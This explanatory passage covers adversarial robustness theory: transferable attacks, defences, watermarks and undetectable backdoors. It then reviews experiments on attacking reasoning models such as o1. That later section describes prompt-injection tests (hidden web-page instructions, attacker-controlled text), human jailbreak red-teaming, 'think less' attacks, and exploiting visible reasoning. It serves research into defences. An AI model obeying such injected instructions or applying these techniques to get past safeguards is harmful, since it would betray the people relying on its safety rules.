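Each attacker does well against one defender and badly against the other. But if the attacker tosses a fair coin to choose between the two rows, both defenders get 60%. A defender who tosses a coin to choose between the columns also gets 60% against both attackers. John von Neumann's min-max theorem shows that the two sides' best random strategies always guarantee the same value, as they do here.

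In the full game, the rows are all attackers of size about √S and the columns are all defenders of that size. Each entry combines the probability of a correct label with a measure of how well the defender's flags separate the attacker's inputs from natural ones. If the game's value is below a chosen threshold, the attacker's random mixture keeps both parts small against every defender, so that mixture is a transferable attack. Otherwise, the defender's mixture does well against every attacker.

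A mixture of every possible circuit would be far too large to use. Richard Lipton and Neal Young had shown that a uniform mixture of relatively few strategies is almost as good, and that the number needed grows only as the logarithm of the number of opposing strategies. There are roughly s²ˢ circuits with s gates, and the logarithm of that number is 2s·ln(s), so the mixture needs on the order of s·log(s) circuits of s gates each. The total is a little more than s² gates, which is why the theorem has a quadratic gap.

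The defender's mixture still has to become a defence with a published model. The defender publishes an ordinary learned classifier f and uses the mixture in the flagging rule. A secret coin toss during training selects one of two checks:

1. flag an input when the mixture finds it suspicious;
2. flag an input when the mixture's label differs from f's.

If an attacker finds inputs that f mislabels but the mixture labels correctly, the second check flags them more often than it flags natural inputs. If the attacker also fools the mixture, the mixture's own flags must reveal the attack, because otherwise the attacker would have held the defender's payoff below the value of the game.

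Głuch, Goldwasser and Struss are too optimistic when they call the theorem good news either way, on the grounds that a defender can either use the defence or know that there is no point in trying harder. The proof shows that a suitable circuit exists without giving a practical way to find it. For circuits of just 1,000 gates, each side has around 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ strategies. A defender who searches and fails can't tell whether no defence exists or the search was poor.

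### From three possibilities to two

The earlier paper by Głuch and colleagues had already proved that every learnable classification task has a transferable attack, an adversarial defence or a watermark. A watermark lets the person who trained a model prove that someone else has copied it. The trainer plants hidden errors in the model and keeps a set of natural-looking inputs that trigger them. Someone who copies the model and lacks the computation to retrain it will misclassify these inputs, while someone who trains a model independently can classify them correctly. Planted errors can also be malicious. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that cryptography can be used to plant weaknesses that no efficient inspection can find.

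The later work removes the watermark as a separate possibility. The inputs that test for a watermark look natural and fool every small defender, so they are a transferable attack. The earlier theorem therefore implies that an attack or a defence exists, but with weaker guarantees than the later work gives. For an attack that makes defenders err on 10% of inputs, the earlier proof allows the rate of flags to change by up to 80 percentage points, compared with one point in the later proof. The bound on the defence's error under attack falls from 44% in the earlier proof to 25% in the later one.

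Głuch and colleagues also suggested a rule of thumb. A defender facing an attacker with computing budget T should need a budget of about T² to build a defence if one exists, and failure at T² is evidence for a transferable attack. The same objection applies, since the theorem is about the best possible circuit, not the one a particular training method finds.

An attacker doesn't always need more computation than the defender. In another example from Głuch and colleagues, a hidden line through the centre of a circle separates points labelled 0 from points labelled 1. Half of the natural inputs are encrypted points, and the encryption lets a defender compute an encrypted answer without seeing the point. The attacker uses roughly 100 examples to locate the line to within about 1%, then encrypts a random point close to it.

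A defender with about 10,000 examples might mislabel only 0.1% of all points, but these mistakes are concentrated near the line, so it gets about 10% of the attacker's encrypted points wrong. It can't flag these points because all encrypted points look alike. The attacker leaves half of its inputs unencrypted to match the natural mixture, which makes the overall error about 5%, or 50 times the natural rate. Many different ciphertexts encrypt the same correct answer, so this isn't strictly a classification task.

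Transferable attacks can't exist for simple tasks. Głuch and colleagues prove that any such attack gives two distributions that are far apart but that no defender of the given size can distinguish, much like the pairs in Degwekar and colleagues' converse. But generating them may require access to the task's data, so the result doesn't automatically yield a usable cryptographic scheme.

### When a question has many right answers

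In a generative task, such as writing a reply to a question, one input can have many valid answers. The second check in the defence then fails, because f and the mixture can disagree while both are right. Głuch, Goldwasser and Struss prove that the theorem also fails when the gap is slightly less than quadratic. Under cryptographic assumptions, they construct a generative task that has neither a transferable attack nor an adversarial defence.

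The task uses a long computation that working in parallel cannot speed up much. Each question contains the state of this computation after ℓ steps, where ℓ is called the question's level, and a short proof that the state is correct. A valid answer is a later state, at level ℓ + √ℓ or higher, with its own proof. Half of the natural questions are encrypted, again in a way that lets the model compute an answer without seeing the level. Natural questions have low levels, with half at level 1, a quarter at level 2, an eighth at level 3 and so on.

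Suppose a defender can run a million steps of the computation during training. The published model can store some of the states reached along the way, which is enough to answer almost every natural question. An attacker starts with a low-level question and feeds each answer back to the model as the next question. Near level 10,000, each valid answer adds at least 100 levels, and near level 250,000 it adds at least 500. About 2,000 valid answers in a row would take the attacker past level one million, further than the defender got in training, so at some point the model must fail to give a valid answer.

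The attacker encrypts the question the model failed on and submits it. The encryption hides the level, so the defender can't tell that the question is unusual. The attacker sends such a question only half the time to match the natural mixture, and the proof guarantees an error rate of about a quarter.

A defender could try to thwart an attacker by publishing a model that works better on encrypted questions than on plain ones. An attacker who tested only plain questions would then learn little. Głuch, Goldwasser and Struss prevent this by attaching a decryption key to every encrypted natural question. The key doesn't decrypt that question, but the attacker can collect such keys, encrypt its own test questions to match them, and read the model's encrypted replies.

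A defender that can still compute after receiving the question does much better. It continues the computation from the state in the question for √ℓ steps, working under encryption if necessary. At level one million, this is 1,000 steps, a thousandth of the computation used in training. Głuch, Goldwasser and Struss call this an active adversarial defence. Ignoring smaller factors, it uses S computation for training and √S for each question, and it withstands attackers of size O(S).

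No published model trained with O(S) computation is safe on this task, even from attackers whose size is only about √S times the computation needed to run the model once. The task has no transferable attack either, because the active defender's procedure for answering questions defeats every attacker of size O(S) on its own.

The result holds only if the published model's computation per question is limited to well below √S. Without this limit, the defender could publish the whole answering procedure as its model. The theorem shows that a large amount of computation in training can't replace a modest amount on the particular question the attacker has chosen. Because of the limit, it doesn't show that answering later is better when the computation per question is the same.

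A second version of the task replaces steps of computation with data. A question's level is the number of different digital signatures that someone can prove they have seen. Each training example supplies a new signature. A defender who trains on a million examples needs about 4,000 fresh examples to answer an attacker's question.

Classification tasks can't separate the two kinds of defence in this way, because a defender can run the active procedure inside the flagging rule, and any disagreement with the published model reveals an error. It is still unknown whether every generative task has an attack or a defence when the gap is quadratic or larger, and whether some classification task has neither when the gap is smaller.

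### Experiments with reasoning models

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether more computation per question protects language models from attacks. They used o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The researchers varied how much reasoning they requested, without training the models against the attacks or telling them what form an attack would take.

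In one set of tests, the models had to solve arithmetic and harder mathematical problems while ignoring a marked stretch of text that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make them answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. One attack filled the marked text with examples of the wrong behaviour. In another, a smaller reasoning model wrote up to 25 attacks, learning from each failure. More examples or attempts helped the attacker, but for a fixed amount of attacker effort, the success rate generally fell towards zero as the target model reasoned for longer.

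The team found a similar pattern when a model read a web page containing hidden instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED". It also tested a version of o1 on images that other researchers had altered to fool Google's Bard, changing each colour value by up to 16/255, twice the usual ℓ∞ limit for CIFAR-10. Accuracy generally rose with more reasoning, but the test doesn't show how the model would do against images altered to fool it.

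Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of reasoning. They didn't know which level they were attacking, and they continued until they had 20 successful prompts for each level. The team then tested each level on the 80 prompts that had worked at the other four.

| Reasoning level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
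| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest level roughly doubled the attackers' work compared with the lowest but didn't stop them. The middle three levels needed about the same number of attempts, and the top three differed by one or two prompts out of 80 in the second test.

Zaremba and colleagues also report cases in which more reasoning failed to help:

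- When the content rules were ambiguous, an attacker could remove the harmful intent from a request and still get related information. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning.
- A "think less" attack persuaded the model to cut its reasoning short. It worked well on o1-mini and less well on o1-preview.
- Some models got stuck in unproductive reasoning. At all but the lowest level, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of runs with the longest reasoning than on typical runs.
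- An attacker with white-box access who could replace words with arbitrary vectors succeeded almost every time. Limiting the length of the vectors made longer reasoning useful again, though enough of them still worked.

As reasoning increased, attacks sometimes succeeded more often at first and then less often. With very little reasoning, a model often failed to follow the attacker's instruction to multiply its answer by seven, so the attack failed. With a little more, the model could follow it, and only higher levels of reasoning made the model reliably ignore the instruction.

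These experiments fit the idea behind an active defence, but they don't test the theorem. The team measured the attacker's effort in words, attempts or training steps, so the results give no exponent to compare with the quadratic gap. The theorem also requires the attacker to choose its input before the active defender answers anything, while the human testers could keep trying. The answering procedure that Głuch, Goldwasser and Struss construct doesn't use the trained model, but a reasoning model relies on what it learned in training.

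That training seems to matter. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) found in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that extra computation adds more robustness to models that are already fairly robust. They propose that it helps more when the components of the attacked data resemble the training data, and suggest training on attacked data so that each unit of computation after training helps more. So longer reasoning probably can't compensate for a model's having learned nothing useful about the inputs an attacker will send.

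It also matters whether the attacker can see the reasoning. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that smaller open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 also benefited from longer reasoning. But when the attacker could see the intermediate steps, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. Hiding the steps may not be enough, because attackers can sometimes extract them and can also attack through the outside tools a model uses while it reasons.

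Evidence from image classifiers is less encouraging. Counter-Attack, the defence that attacks its own inputs, is one of many methods that do extra computation after an input arrives. Francesco Croce and colleagues tested several such methods in 2022 against attackers who adapted to them. Głuch, Goldwasser and Struss report that every method tested increased the computation needed to run the classifier, and none improved on defences that used a fixed model.
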